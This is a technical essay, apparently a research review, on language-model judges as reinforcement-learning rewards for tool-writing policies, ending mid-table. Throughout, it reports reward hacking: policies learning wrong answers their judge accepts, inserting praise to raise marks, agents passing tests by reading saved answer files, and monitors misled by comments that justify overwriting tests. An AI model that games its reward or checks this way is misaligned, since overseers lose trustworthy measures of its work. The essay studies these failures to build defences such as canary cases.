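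| Synced copy | A second set of weights, copied again at each sync | Those the policy had at the last sync |
| Larger model of the same family | Several times the compute per verdict | Those that come from similar training data |
| Model from another family | About the same at equal size, plus a prompt to write and test | Those common to most language models |
| Panel | The sum of its members | Those that its members have in common |

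### The policy and its copies

If the live policy is the judge, training changes the judge's weights too, so one update can alter both the tools and the standard used to judge them. Tam and colleagues avoid live weights in SMITH's evaluator because they expect them to make training unstable. SMITH's Self-Judge variant had mixed results, which are weak evidence either way.

A frozen judge applies the same standard throughout training. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on language models for chemistry, argues that a shifting reward makes it unclear which outputs deserve credit, and that with a fixed judge, a higher score can only come from a change in the policy. The judge can't have become more lenient, but the policy may have found outputs that the judge wrongly accepts. This happened in Zhou's self-play runs, where the untrained judge also accepted most of the new wrong answers.

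A frozen copy needn't take much memory if the builder trains only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, as Tam and colleagues do. Switching the adapter off gives the original model back. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sensibly uses different judges for training and evaluating a 35-billion-parameter policy. A frozen copy of the initial policy gives credit during training, while a different model, GLM-5.2, marks the final proofs against reference solutions. The circular judge therefore has no part in measuring the result.

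The main objection to freezing the judge is that a fixed judge may limit a policy that becomes more capable than it. *J-Zero* (2026), a method that trains a question writer, a solver and a judge together, updates the judge for this reason. It also requires that the labels used to train the judge not depend on the judge's own scores. Otherwise, training would reinforce any biases the judge already has.

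A synced copy in a loop like SMITH only partly meets that condition. The policy has learned from exact answers, as a better judge must, but also from the judge's own marks. Syncing is therefore safer when most of the reward comes from outside. SMITH's better results with syncing don't establish that a judge should be synced, because they come from single runs and concern the evaluator.

An updated judge can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. *JET* (2026) evolves a judge for agent programs, outside reinforcement learning. On partly completed tasks, the evolved judge predicted the true reward with about a quarter less error than a judge with a fixed rubric, but the fixed judge was more accurate on complete failures. The fixed judge would therefore be the better choice early in training, when most tools fail completely. A version of the evolved judge without any language-model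 assessment was just as accurate as the full version, with an average error of 0.115 compared with 0.117. Most of the useful learning was therefore in ordinary code, which is easy to inspect and freeze.

Before each sync, a builder could have the new copy mark a fixed set of tools with known labels, and keep the old judge if $t-f$ has fallen. This check takes very little work, but it can't detect faults that are missing from the set.

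### Larger judges

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) compared frozen judges directly. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 solutions from GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems that Zhou also used. Wang trained them with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps in 12 pairings of policy and judge, with two to four runs each. Wang gave the judge the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and the judge replied yes or no without reasoning. The reward was the judge's rescaled probability of replying yes.

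To compare judges, Wang set each one's cut-off so that it accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers before training, and then kept the cut-off fixed. If the false-positive rate starts at $f_0$ and later reaches $f$, the depth of exploitation is

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

At a depth of 0, the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than at the start, and at a depth of 1 it accepts all of them. The table shows seven of the pairings. Accuracy and acceptance are measured on 200 held-out problems, and depth is averaged over steps 101 to 150.

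| Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC before training | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Accuracy, start to step 150 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 0.97 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.81 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 0.41 |
| 1.5B | Llama 3B | 0.70 | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% | 0.80 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
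| 0.5B | Llama 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |

The first row is the closest to self-judging, because the policy and the judge are differently fine-tuned versions of the same 1.5B model. The judge ended up accepting almost everything, while accuracy fell by 18 points. Reaching a depth of 0.5 took about 21 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge.

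The 7B judge kept accuracy from falling but didn't raise it, and the share of wrong answers the judge accepted still rose from 22% to 54%. In one accepted answer, the 1.5B policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31. Wang and a language model read 20 accepted wrong answers from each of 11 pairings. Most were fluent solutions with a faulty plan, and about a quarter contained an arithmetic slip. Some of the 7B judge's apparent errors were errors in Wang's answer checker, and correcting for them lowers the depth for the 1.5B policy from 0.41 to 0.37.

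As a control, Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6, so the judges caused its failure to improve when they supplied the reward. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, and the interval includes zero. Its flat accuracy under the 7B judge may therefore have little to do with the judge.

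Accuracy on training samples made the improvement look much larger. With the 1.5B judge, the share of correct attempts by the 1.5B policy rose from 49% to 66% by step 50. In four other pairings with a similar rise, Wang found that the policy's random samples had mostly converged on the answer it gave when it always took the most probable token. The accuracy of that answer had not detectably changed. A builder who labels training samples should therefore also test the policy's most probable output on held-out tasks.

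### What a judge's AUC can predict

Across the 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC before training were exploited less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each of the three families, the larger judge was also exploited less deeply. AUC is therefore a reasonable basis for a first choice among judges, but far from a complete guide. The three judges at the bottom of the table differ by only 0.06 in AUC, yet their exploitation depths range from 0.37 to 0.85.

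Alternatively, the gap in ability between judge and policy may matter more than the judge's own quality. Two comparisons that Wang specified in advance count against this explanation. In one, the 0.5B policy was paired with a 3B judge and the 1.5B policy with a 7B judge. The gap was larger for the smaller policy, but its judge reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. Over all 12 pairings, however, the data can't separate the two explanations, partly because the same few policies and judges recur. If the gap matters, a judge that is safe at the start may become unsafe as the policy improves.

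Wang's judges had at most 8 billion parameters, did no reasoning, and graded only one kind of problem. The judge was smaller than the policy in only one pairing, and there it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The results therefore don't show how a much weaker judge would do, or whether a large model that reasons before its verdict would resist better.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested larger models, including Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, as judges that watch for reward hacking. They performed about equally well on a fixed validation set, but the more capable ones tended to stay more accurate during training and left less hacking at the end. Similar validation scores before training are therefore a poor reason to pick the cheaper judge. When GLM 5.1 reasoned before giving its verdict, it seemed more easily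 misled by code comments that justified overwriting the tests. A judge of tools could grade correctness on a copy of the code without comments, and read the comments only when grading clarity.

### Judges from another family

Using a judge from a different model family didn't help in Wang's runs, although Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most when models judged answers from other families. The 1.5B policy's accuracy fell to 44% under the 3B Llama judge, compared with 59% under a Qwen judge of the same size. The Llama judge had a much lower AUC, and any benefit from being unrelated was too small to make up for it.

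Zhou tested whether unrelated judges would catch the errors that a policy had learned to get past its own judge. After Qwen3-4B had trained on its own verdicts, other models graded its answers to the 1,319 test questions. The table gives the results for one training run.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | $t-f$, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy itself | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
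| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |

These judges were not used in training, so the policy had not just learned to exploit a peculiarity of Qwen3-4B. Llama accepted only 9 points more of the wrong answers than before, but it also accepted fewer correct ones, and it lost most of its ability to tell the two apart.

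Zhou also trained a Qwen policy with Llama as the judge. At the end of training, the judge-truth gap was 40 points, compared with 61 when Qwen3-4B judged itself on the same 128 audit questions. Zhou counts this as a failed defence, which is fair given the size of the remaining gap, but reducing inflation by about a third is still useful.

Wang's results suggest that errors that fool one judge don't always fool another. Wrong answers that had got past the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly fooled a 3B Llama model, with depths of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. Those that had got past the 3B and 7B judges fooled it somewhat more, with depths between 0.07 and 0.36. Perhaps a policy can satisfy a weak judge with errors that other models would detect, while a strong judge leaves only errors that are hard for any model to detect.

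A new judge also needs a new prompt. Zhou used Llama-3.1-8B to grade programs. With a strict prompt, it accepted 10% of the correct programs and none of the wrong ones. With a more balanced prompt, it accepted 97% of the correct programs and 92% of the wrong ones. It was almost useless for grading programs with either prompt, although it had been a tolerable judge of mathematics.

Broader studies help explain why using a judge from a different model family achieves so little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Models with shared characteristics agreed more often, and so did more accurate models in general. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that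 models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. The 0.77 figure probably overstates how alike the models are, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. All three studies measured answers rather than verdicts on tools.

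### Panels

A panel of judges is only useful to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether one sentence follows from another. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they carry as much information as

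$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6.

Choosing judges from different families made little difference. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44 and other pairs 0.39, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from two families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

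People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers and the labels are fixed. The panel scored 92.7% there, and its best member scored 95.5%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat higher figure, 3.5 independent judges for a panel of ten open models, and also finds that changing the family, prompt style or training seed doesn't remove the shared errors. A builder with a labelled sample of tools would therefore do better to use the sample to find the best single judge than to run all nine.

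Training makes a panel of judges less reliable. Suppose half of the policy's wrong tools look careless and half look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 10% of the careless ones and 90% of the convincing ones. Each judge then accepts half of all the wrong tools. If the judges' errors were unrelated, all three would accept a wrong tool 12.5% of the time. But the convincing tools tend to fool all three, so even if the judges err independently within each group, they all accept a wrong tool about 37% of the time. If training shifts the mix until 95% of the wrong tools look convincing, that figure rises to about 69%.

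| Rule for accepting a tool | Wrong tools accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 50% | 86% |
| Majority of three | 50% | 92% |
| All three | 37% | 69% |

Requiring unanimity still gives the lowest rate, but it can't distinguish a convincing wrong tool from a correct one. If each judge accepts 90% of both kinds, all three accept 73% of each. Averaging the scores has the same problem, because the two kinds of tool get the same average.

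Zhou proves a general version of this. Let $s$ be how plausible a wrong output looks, and $q_i(s)$ the chance that judge $i$ accepts it. If every $q_i$ rises with $s$, and the judges' verdicts are otherwise independent, then the share of wrong outputs that three judges all accept is

$$f_{\text{all}} = \text{mean}\big[\,q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s)\,\big] \ge f_1 f_2 f_3$$

The mean is over all wrong outputs, and $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are the judges' separate false-positive rates. Requiring unanimity therefore never works better than it would with unrelated judges. Zhou extends the argument to every rule under which an extra vote to accept never turns acceptance into rejection, such as majority voting and averaging. All of these rules accept more wrong outputs as those outputs become more plausible. The proof assumes that the judges respond only to plausibility, but a judge that runs the code,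 for example, could reject a tool that looks perfect.

The measurements fit this account fairly well. In the run described above, a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma that had to be unanimous accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44%. The average after training was 65% over three runs. Judges that erred independently at the same individual rates would have accepted 47% in that run. Llama alone accepted 57%, so the other two judges caught almost none of the wrong answers it missed. When Zhou used the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

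Panels of judges do somewhat better on programs from policies that weren't trained to get past them. Three judges individually accepted 26%, 45% and 60% of wrong programs, and all three accepted the same 16%. That is still 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

### Commit-first judging

Zhou attributes all these failures to the judge seeing a finished answer and being biased towards it. A Qwen3-4B judge told to recompute the answer and to reject when uncertain still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then left the answer in view but required the judge to write "My answer:" and its own result before comparing the two. The judge accepted the policy's answer only if they matched, and its false-positive rate fell to 1.2%.

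The 1.2% comes from an audit of 128 questions, so it probably represents a single wrong answer, but a larger test supports it. When the judge solved all 1,319 questions without seeing the policy's answers, it accepted 97% of the correct answers and about 1% of the wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B improved almost as much when it had to commit to an answer first; its $t-f$ rose from 0.08 to 0.91.

If a question has one correct answer, and the judge works independently, its own accuracy determines its error rates:

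$$t = a_{\text{right}}, \qquad f \le 1 - a_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $a_{\text{right}}$ is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy got right, and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ is its accuracy on those that the policy got wrong. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so $f$ can't exceed the judge's own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the questions, so the limit is 7%. A judge that accepts 71.9% of wrong answers after being told to recompute can't be working independently. A builder can use the same comparison to test any judge whose task has answers to match.

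Commit-first judging also kept the reward reliable during training. In three runs with Qwen3-4B, a judge that solved each question without seeing the answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. In three runs with Gemma-3-12B as the policy, the judge's pass rate stayed within one question of true accuracy. The policies didn't become more accurate, but the runs were too short to show whether a policy would eventually learn from such a judge.

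The low error rates depend on the judge having unusually more room to reason than the policy. The policy had to answer with almost no reasoning and got about 21% of the questions right, while the same model got 93% right as the judge. Some of the improvement over ordinary judging may also come from extra room to reason. In the Gemma runs, the ordinary judge had to reply within 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the questions had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning mode turned on.

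A policy that already reasons as well as it can has no such advantage over a copy of itself. In the majority-voting example, half of the ten bit-counting tools return 9 instead of 14. A copy of the policy that commits to an answer in the same way will also give 9 half the time and 14 four times in ten, so it is more likely to accept a tool that returns 9 than one that returns 14. Over many attempts, this is the same as rewarding each tool by its share of agreement, which makes the common mistake more common. Commit-first judging removes the influence of the displayed answer, but it can't remove a misconception that the judge and the policy share.

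Requiring the judge to solve each problem first also removes the advantage of tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Simonds and colleagues improved a policy using GPT-4o as the judge, although GPT-4o scored lower than the policy on the exam. If GPT-4o had needed to solve each integral first, it could have rewarded correct answers only on the integrals it could solve.

In Zhou's experiments on code, committing to a solution before judging made the results worse when the judge couldn't do the task. When Qwen3-1.7B chose among its own 16 programs per problem, committing first to a sketch of a solution widened the gap between its pass rate and the true one from 59 to 64 points, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. When Qwen3-8B judged the same programs, committing first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points. The 14B model did no better than the 8B model, and making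 the judges write a complete program instead of a sketch changed little.

For tools, the remaining 23 points are a more realistic guide than the 1.2% from mathematics. Two correct programs can look different, so the judge still has to assess whether the policy's program works. The limit on $f$ doesn't apply to that assessment.

### What a judge of tools could commit to

Zhou leaves the extension to open-ended outputs for future work, so these applications to tools are untested inferences. In the simplest, the judge reads the task and ten inputs, but not the tool, and writes the result it expects for each input. A program then runs the tool and counts the matches. If the judge gets each result right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a correct tool matches all ten only 35% of the time, so the program should accept a tool with, say, at least seven matches. A correct tool then passes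 99% of the time.

Inputs are hard to choose because the ones that are easiest for the judge may reveal the least about the tool. A model can count the 1-bits of a small number more reliably than those of 76,778,227, but a tool that reads only the lowest 16 bits will still give the correct count for every number below 65,536.

The judge could instead write its own function from the same four examples, and a program would run both functions on several hundred inputs. The model then does no arithmetic, so large numbers are as easy to test as small ones. Where several results are valid, as in Countdown, two correct tools may return different expressions, so the program has to check that each one reaches the target. Otherwise, a disagreement shows that at least one function is wrong but doesn't show which one, so a person or a third model has to look at some of these cases.

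Two functions from the same model can still agree because they share a mistake. If the judge and the policy both interpret the polynomial task as limited to quadratics, their solvers may fail on cubics in the same way. The builder should therefore give the judge something the policy lacked, such as more time to reason, the ability to run code, a wider range of examples or different weights.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained judges to use one of these advantages. The judges write code, run it and read the output, up to three times, before giving a verdict. They outperformed strong judges that reason only in text by up to 6.4% when scoring single answers and 7.7% when comparing pairs. Training required about 26,000 examples with known preferences. Because the benchmarks were fixed, the results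 don't show how well the judges would hold up against a policy that trains on their verdicts.

Commitment is harder to apply to a schema, because clarity has no expected value to check against. A judge could read only the schema, write the call it would make for a given question, and predict the result. A program could then make the call. SMITH's evaluator already does something close to this, so it may be better to leave the schema to an evaluator and use the committed judge only for the code.

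When no available judge can do the task, a builder can measure whether a tool helps instead of asking for an opinion. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SIRI*, do this for strategies that an agent writes for itself while learning household and web-shopping tasks. The agent attempts each task both with and without the retrieved strategies, and the difference in average reward, $\Delta$, updates a running estimate of each strategy's usefulness:

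$$u \leftarrow \alpha u + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much weight past results keep. A strategy becomes active only after several uses, and only if its estimate is high enough. Averaging over tasks makes the estimate less noisy than one from a single pair of runs, and no model has to decide whether the strategy looks right. However, the environment has to report whether the agent succeeded, and strategies retrieved together all get the same credit.

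## Combining the judge with tests and auditing the run

A builder who can run the policy's tools will often want a judge as well, to catch faults the tests may miss, such as a vague parameter description. The tests and the judge will sometimes disagree about a tool, and the rule for combining their scores then determines which one the policy learns from.

### A collapse after a sync

Tam and colleagues describe an early SMITH run that they think went wrong in this way. The reward was the sum of a format score of up to 1 point, the share of eight test questions that the evaluator got right, and half the score from the judge, a fixed Qwen3-30B model. After step 5, the training program loaded the policy's latest weights into the evaluator. Over the next two steps, the share of tools that failed the structural check rose from 2.6% to 28.6%. About half of the failed schemas named a function that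 didn't exist in the code, and the rest had the wrong parameters.

The fourth column below is calculated from the two before it. Failed tools count as zero in the third column.

| Step | Failed the structural check | Test accuracy, all tools | Test accuracy, tools that passed the check | Mean judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 38.6% | 59% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 10.4% | 46.6% | 52% | 0.61 |
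| 3 | 2.1% | 55.7% | 57% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 9.4% | 68.4% | 75% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 66.2% | 68% | 0.72 |
| 6 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 66% | 0.56 |
| 7 | 28.6% | 33.2% | 46% | 0.45 |

Tam and colleagues attribute almost all of the fall in test accuracy to the structural failures. This is right for step 6, where the tools that passed the check did nearly as well as before. But at step 7, the tools that passed also scored about 20 points lower. The new evaluator may have been worse at using tools, but the unchanged judge also gave lower marks, so the tools had probably got worse. Some of the fall may also come from the mix of tasks, since the same figure had risen by 18 points between steps 3 and 4.

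### Did partial credit cause it?

Tam and colleagues blame a mismatch between two penalties. When a schema names a missing function, the structural check gives zero and ends the attempt, but the judge's scoring rule only halves the judge's score. In their example, the judge gives such a tool 0.4, which the coefficient of 0.5 reduces to 0.2, so a tool that can't run receives a positive reward.

Under GRPO, a positive reward makes a tool more likely only if it exceeds the mean reward of the tool's group. A tool that earns 0.2 therefore needs a group mean below 0.2, and the average reward in this run was never below 1.36. A single group's mean can be far below that average, but only if nearly all of the group's attempts fail.

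Two other details count against this explanation. The team reports that the failed attempts ended before the judge saw them, so the judge can't have given them partial credit. Also, none of the schemas at step 5 named a missing function. The few failures at that step all had the wrong parameters, so the last update before the jump could not have rewarded a misnamed tool.

Tam and colleagues also suggest that the policy learned to write tools with several helper functions because these scored well between steps 3 and 5. In their account, training made such tools more common until the policy could no longer reliably name the right function in the schema. This explanation is more plausible, and it doesn't depend on partial credit. The tests could have reinforced the style just as well as the judge did. But the team shows only one example of the fault and doesn't report how common helper functions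 were at each step, so the explanation is still a guess.

The new evaluator can't have caused the failures at step 6, because the structural check doesn't use it. A fault in loading the weights could have, if it also affected the model writing the tools. Sampling a few hundred tools from the saved checkpoint on a separate server would have tested this.

To repair this, the team changed the judge's scoring rule so that a missing function gets zero there too, and instructed the judge to look for the named function first. They also added two scored examples, one of this fault and one of a named function that only calls another. Tam and colleagues don't report any results after the repair. It's also unclear whether the final system kept it, because the published reward formula still halves the score for any mismatch, and the full judge prompt in the paper has neither the instruction nor the two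 examples. In the final system, a mismatch no longer ends the attempt, so the judge does score misnamed tools and can give them the partial credit that couldn't have done harm in the early run.

According to the record, structural failures jumped after one update and explain most of the first drop in test accuracy, but their cause is unknown. The advice to make the judge and the fixed checks agree is still sensible, because a contradiction between them can only weaken the signal.

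### Ways to combine the scores

Suppose the policy writes three bit-counting tools, and SMITH's 16 test questions and 0.5-point format score apply.

- The plain tool counts every bit and passes all 16 tests, but its schema is terse, and the judge gives it 2 out of 5.
- The polished tool has a detailed schema and careful comments, and the judge gives it 5. But it reads only the lowest 26 bits, so it's right only for the 12 test numbers below 67,108,864.
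- The misnamed tool has good code, but its schema names a function that the code doesn't define, so it fails the format check and every test. The judge gives it 4, which the scoring rule halves to 2.

If the program adds half the judge's rescaled score to the other rewards, the totals are 1.70, 1.75 and 0.20, so the polished tool ranks first even though it is wrong. The table shows the GRPO advantages under this rule and four others.

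| Rule | Plain (correct) | Polished (wrong) | Misnamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add half the judge's score | +0.67 | +0.74 | −1.41 |
| Normalise the judge's score separately, then add half | +0.54 | +1.22 | −1.75 |
| Count the judge only if the format check passes | +0.68 | +0.74 | −1.41 |
| Count the judge only if all 16 tests pass | +1.00 | +0.37 | −1.37 |
| Use the judge only to break ties | +0.89 | +0.51 | −1.40 |

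Separate axes make the problem worse here, because the judge's scores vary less than the test results and normalising gives both the same spread.

Tam and colleagues recommend gating, which means ignoring the judge whenever the fixed check gives zero. Using the format check as the gate removes the misnamed tool's 0.2 points but doesn't affect the polished tool's score, because that tool passes the check. Using the 16 tests as the gate puts the plain tool clearly first. The polished tool still gets a positive advantage, because it's better than the one that doesn't run.

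However, with a strict gate, the judge's score contributes almost nothing early in training, because few tools pass every test. The gate also excludes the score when the evaluator misuses a correct function because its schema is vague, which is where the score might help most. One compromise is to multiply the judge's score by the test accuracy before adding it. The totals are then 1.70, 1.63 and 0, so the correct tool scores highest, but only by 0.07.

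To use the judge only as a tie-breaker, a builder can give its score a coefficient below 0.0625, the value of one test question, so that it can't outweigh a correct answer. But dividing by the standard deviation can undo this. If eight tools all fail every test, their rewards differ only by the judge's small contributions, and the division turns those differences into advantages of normal size. The policy then learns to write the kind of wrong tool the judge scores highest. Applying the tie-break only to tools that pass the tests avoids this, and leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, keeps the effect small. The division also amplifies the judge's scores in tied groups when the program simply adds them to the test scores.

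Tam and colleagues didn't train with either gating or tie-breaking, so the table shows what each rule rewards but not which one produces the best policy. For a task with reliable tests, I expect the strict gate or the tie-break to be the safer starting point.

The judge's graded score is also likely to be a better reward than a yes-or-no verdict. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models with GRPO to avoid harmful answers. Their judge, a commercial model called Jev, returns the probability that an answer is harmful. When the reward was one minus this probability, the share of answers that were harmful but confidently passed by Jev fell in all 11 runs. When they rounded the probability to 0 or 1, that share rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points in two runs. With rounding, 92% of the groups of answers to harmful prompts had identical rewards and so produced no update,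 compared with 70–75% with the unrounded probability. They tested rounding on only one of the two models, and another language model decided which answers were harmful.

### A small anchor in the reward

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) combined a judge with fixed checks in the opposite proportion to SMITH. They trained a model to predict what a computer environment would return after an agent's action, such as the output of a terminal command. A judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities. For some of the data, a program also marked the prediction right or wrong. The judge's scores counted nine times as much as the program's result.

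The policy learned to insert praise, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", into its predictions and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. This raised its marks without making the predictions more accurate. In response, the researchers used the program's verdict as an anchor that praise couldn't influence, instructed the judge to mark predictable content by exact match, and gave it only the text inside the prediction tags, which excluded the policy's reasoning.

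With a one-tenth share, the program's check has little influence on the score. The judge's marks add up to between 5 and 25, and the program's verdict is worth 0 or 25. If the two are weighted 9 to 1 within each score, failing the program's check loses 2.5 points, while one extra mark on each of the five qualities gains 4.5. Praise that raises the marks by about 0.6 on average would make up for a wrong prediction. Zuo and colleagues don't report a run without the program's check or how common the praise was afterwards, so it isn't clear which of the three measures worked.

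Praise is harder to remove from tools, because a schema has to describe what the tool does. "Solves polynomials of any degree" is useful documentation if the tool can do that, but otherwise it's just flattery. A builder can test such a claim, in this case by giving the tool a cubic to solve.

### Giving fixed checks the last word

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) argues that a language model's approval should never override a failed mechanical check. The evidence comes from commercial systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. The results apply to reinforcement learning only by analogy, because no weights change and each result comes from a single run. Still, several of the failures could occur just as easily in a training loop.

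In one case, the system was trying to improve the instructions for a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the entire marking guide with a placeholder, and the judge's replies became unreadable. The scoring program silently recorded a 3 for each of them. A constant 3 was closer on average to the human ratings than the original judge's scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the empty guide. In a tool loop, the equivalent mistake would be giving a default score to any reply the program can't parse. A policy that learned to confuse the judge could then get that default for tools that deserve less.

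The same project shows how misleading a small tuning set can be. The judge's ratings matched the reference ratings exactly on 80% of the 15 code directories used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes the 15, as it appears to, the judge matched 12 of those and 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting may not explain all of this drop, because the reference ratings for the 15 came from people, while those for the other 39 came from a model tuned to the people's ratings.

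Rewriting the judge's marking guide over four rounds didn't improve its agreement. Asking the judge to give reasons before the score, instead of after it, raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. This added five directories out of 54, but the total was only three higher than with the original guide. Putting the reasons first takes little effort and is worth trying, but the evidence is thin.

The fixed checks stopped or reversed 13 changes in about 50 rounds. Six of the 13 had passed the mechanical checks and been approved by a model reviewer, but lowered the pass rate when the system ran them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi also found that the written rules allowed three new examples per change while the mechanical check allowed only one, so the optimiser could follow its instructions and still fail the check. SMITH's judge and structural check disagreed in a similar way. Generating both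 the check and the prompt from a single file of limits would prevent this.

### What to log at each step

The average reward hides too much to be the only metric monitored. In the SMITH run, it peaked at step 5, one step before the collapse. Tam and colleagues recommend logging each kind of structural failure separately, with an alert at 10%. That alert would have caught the collapse at step 6 but given no advance warning, because the failure rates were also low at step 5. It would also have fired at steps 1 and 2, so it needs to start after the first few steps. The alert is still useful because it points directly to the schemas.

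For each step, a builder should log at least:

- the rate of each structural failure, such as a missing function or a wrong parameter
- test accuracy for all tools, and separately for those that pass the structural check
- the judge's mark for each quality, and how often its reply is unreadable
- the length of the code, the comments and the schema
- the share of groups in which the tests all tie, since the judge alone may be deciding those

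The separate marks matter because they can change at different rates. In Zuo and colleagues' training, the format mark made 90% of its eventual gain within 90 steps, while the mark for consistency with earlier events took about 250. An early rise in the average may therefore reflect little more than tidier formatting.

Once there are labels, it is worth tracking both the judge's false-positive rate, $f$, and the share of all tools that are wrong but accepted, $(1-p)f$, where $p$ is the tools' accuracy. Suppose $p$ rises from 20% to 70% while $f$ rises from 30% to 50%. The judge now catches a smaller share of the wrong tools, but the share of all tools that are wrong but accepted has fallen from 24% to 15%. Training is removing detectable faults faster than those the judge misses. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in most of their runs with Jev's probability as the reward. If both measures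 rise, as they did in Zhou's self-play, the policy is shifting toward faults that the judge misses.

### The hidden anchor and the human sample

A hidden anchor needs its own task prompts, which never appear in training, and its own test questions. At each check, the policy writes one new tool per prompt, a program runs the tools on the test questions, and the judge gives its verdicts separately. Comparing the verdicts with the test results gives $t$, $f$ and the judge-truth gap for the policy's current tools.

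The anchor should also include a few questions that a tool can pass only by cheating, which Wahi calls canary cases. In one of Wahi's systems, agents scored 47 out of 47 by reading saved answer files. One of the 47 cases had an absurd expected answer, so passing it showed that the agents had cheated. Their score fell to 68.1% once they could no longer see the files.

SMITH's design could leak test answers to the policy. The training program attaches the answers to each build prompt in a hidden block and strips the block before the policy sees the prompt. If the stripping ever failed, the policy could write a tool that looks up the answers. To detect this, a builder could add a bit-counting question with a deliberately wrong listed answer of 9,041 and leave it out of the reward. No working tool would return that number, so a tool that did would almost certainly have copied it.

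People are most useful for labeling what a program can't, mainly whether a schema is clear and whether the test answers are right. They should read new tools each time, because an old sample contains the mistakes of an earlier policy. The sample should include extra cases where the judge and the tests disagree, and the builder then has to reweight the results to match how often those cases actually occur.

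Lee and colleagues used two reference judges that never affected the reward, and had two people label 200 answers from the end of training. When a second language model served as the reward judge, one reference judge measured no change in the harmful answers that got through, while the other measured roughly twice as many in one of the two runs. But the reference judges also flagged too many answers as harmful. Among the answers that Jev had confidently passed and the main reference judge had flagged, people judged only 13.3% to be harmful. A reference judge can therefore give a sign that something is changing, but human labels or tests are needed to measure the size of the problem.

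The two people also disagreed often, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.21, where 1 is perfect. Before relying on human labels for schemas, a builder should have two people label the same 50 schemas and rewrite the labeling guidelines if they disagree often.

### How small a change an audit can detect

Suppose a builder checks 200 tools at step 20 and another 200 at step 40, and about 60% are correct. The two results must differ by more than

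$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.096$$

or about 10 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level.

| Tools in each check | Smallest difference that stands out |
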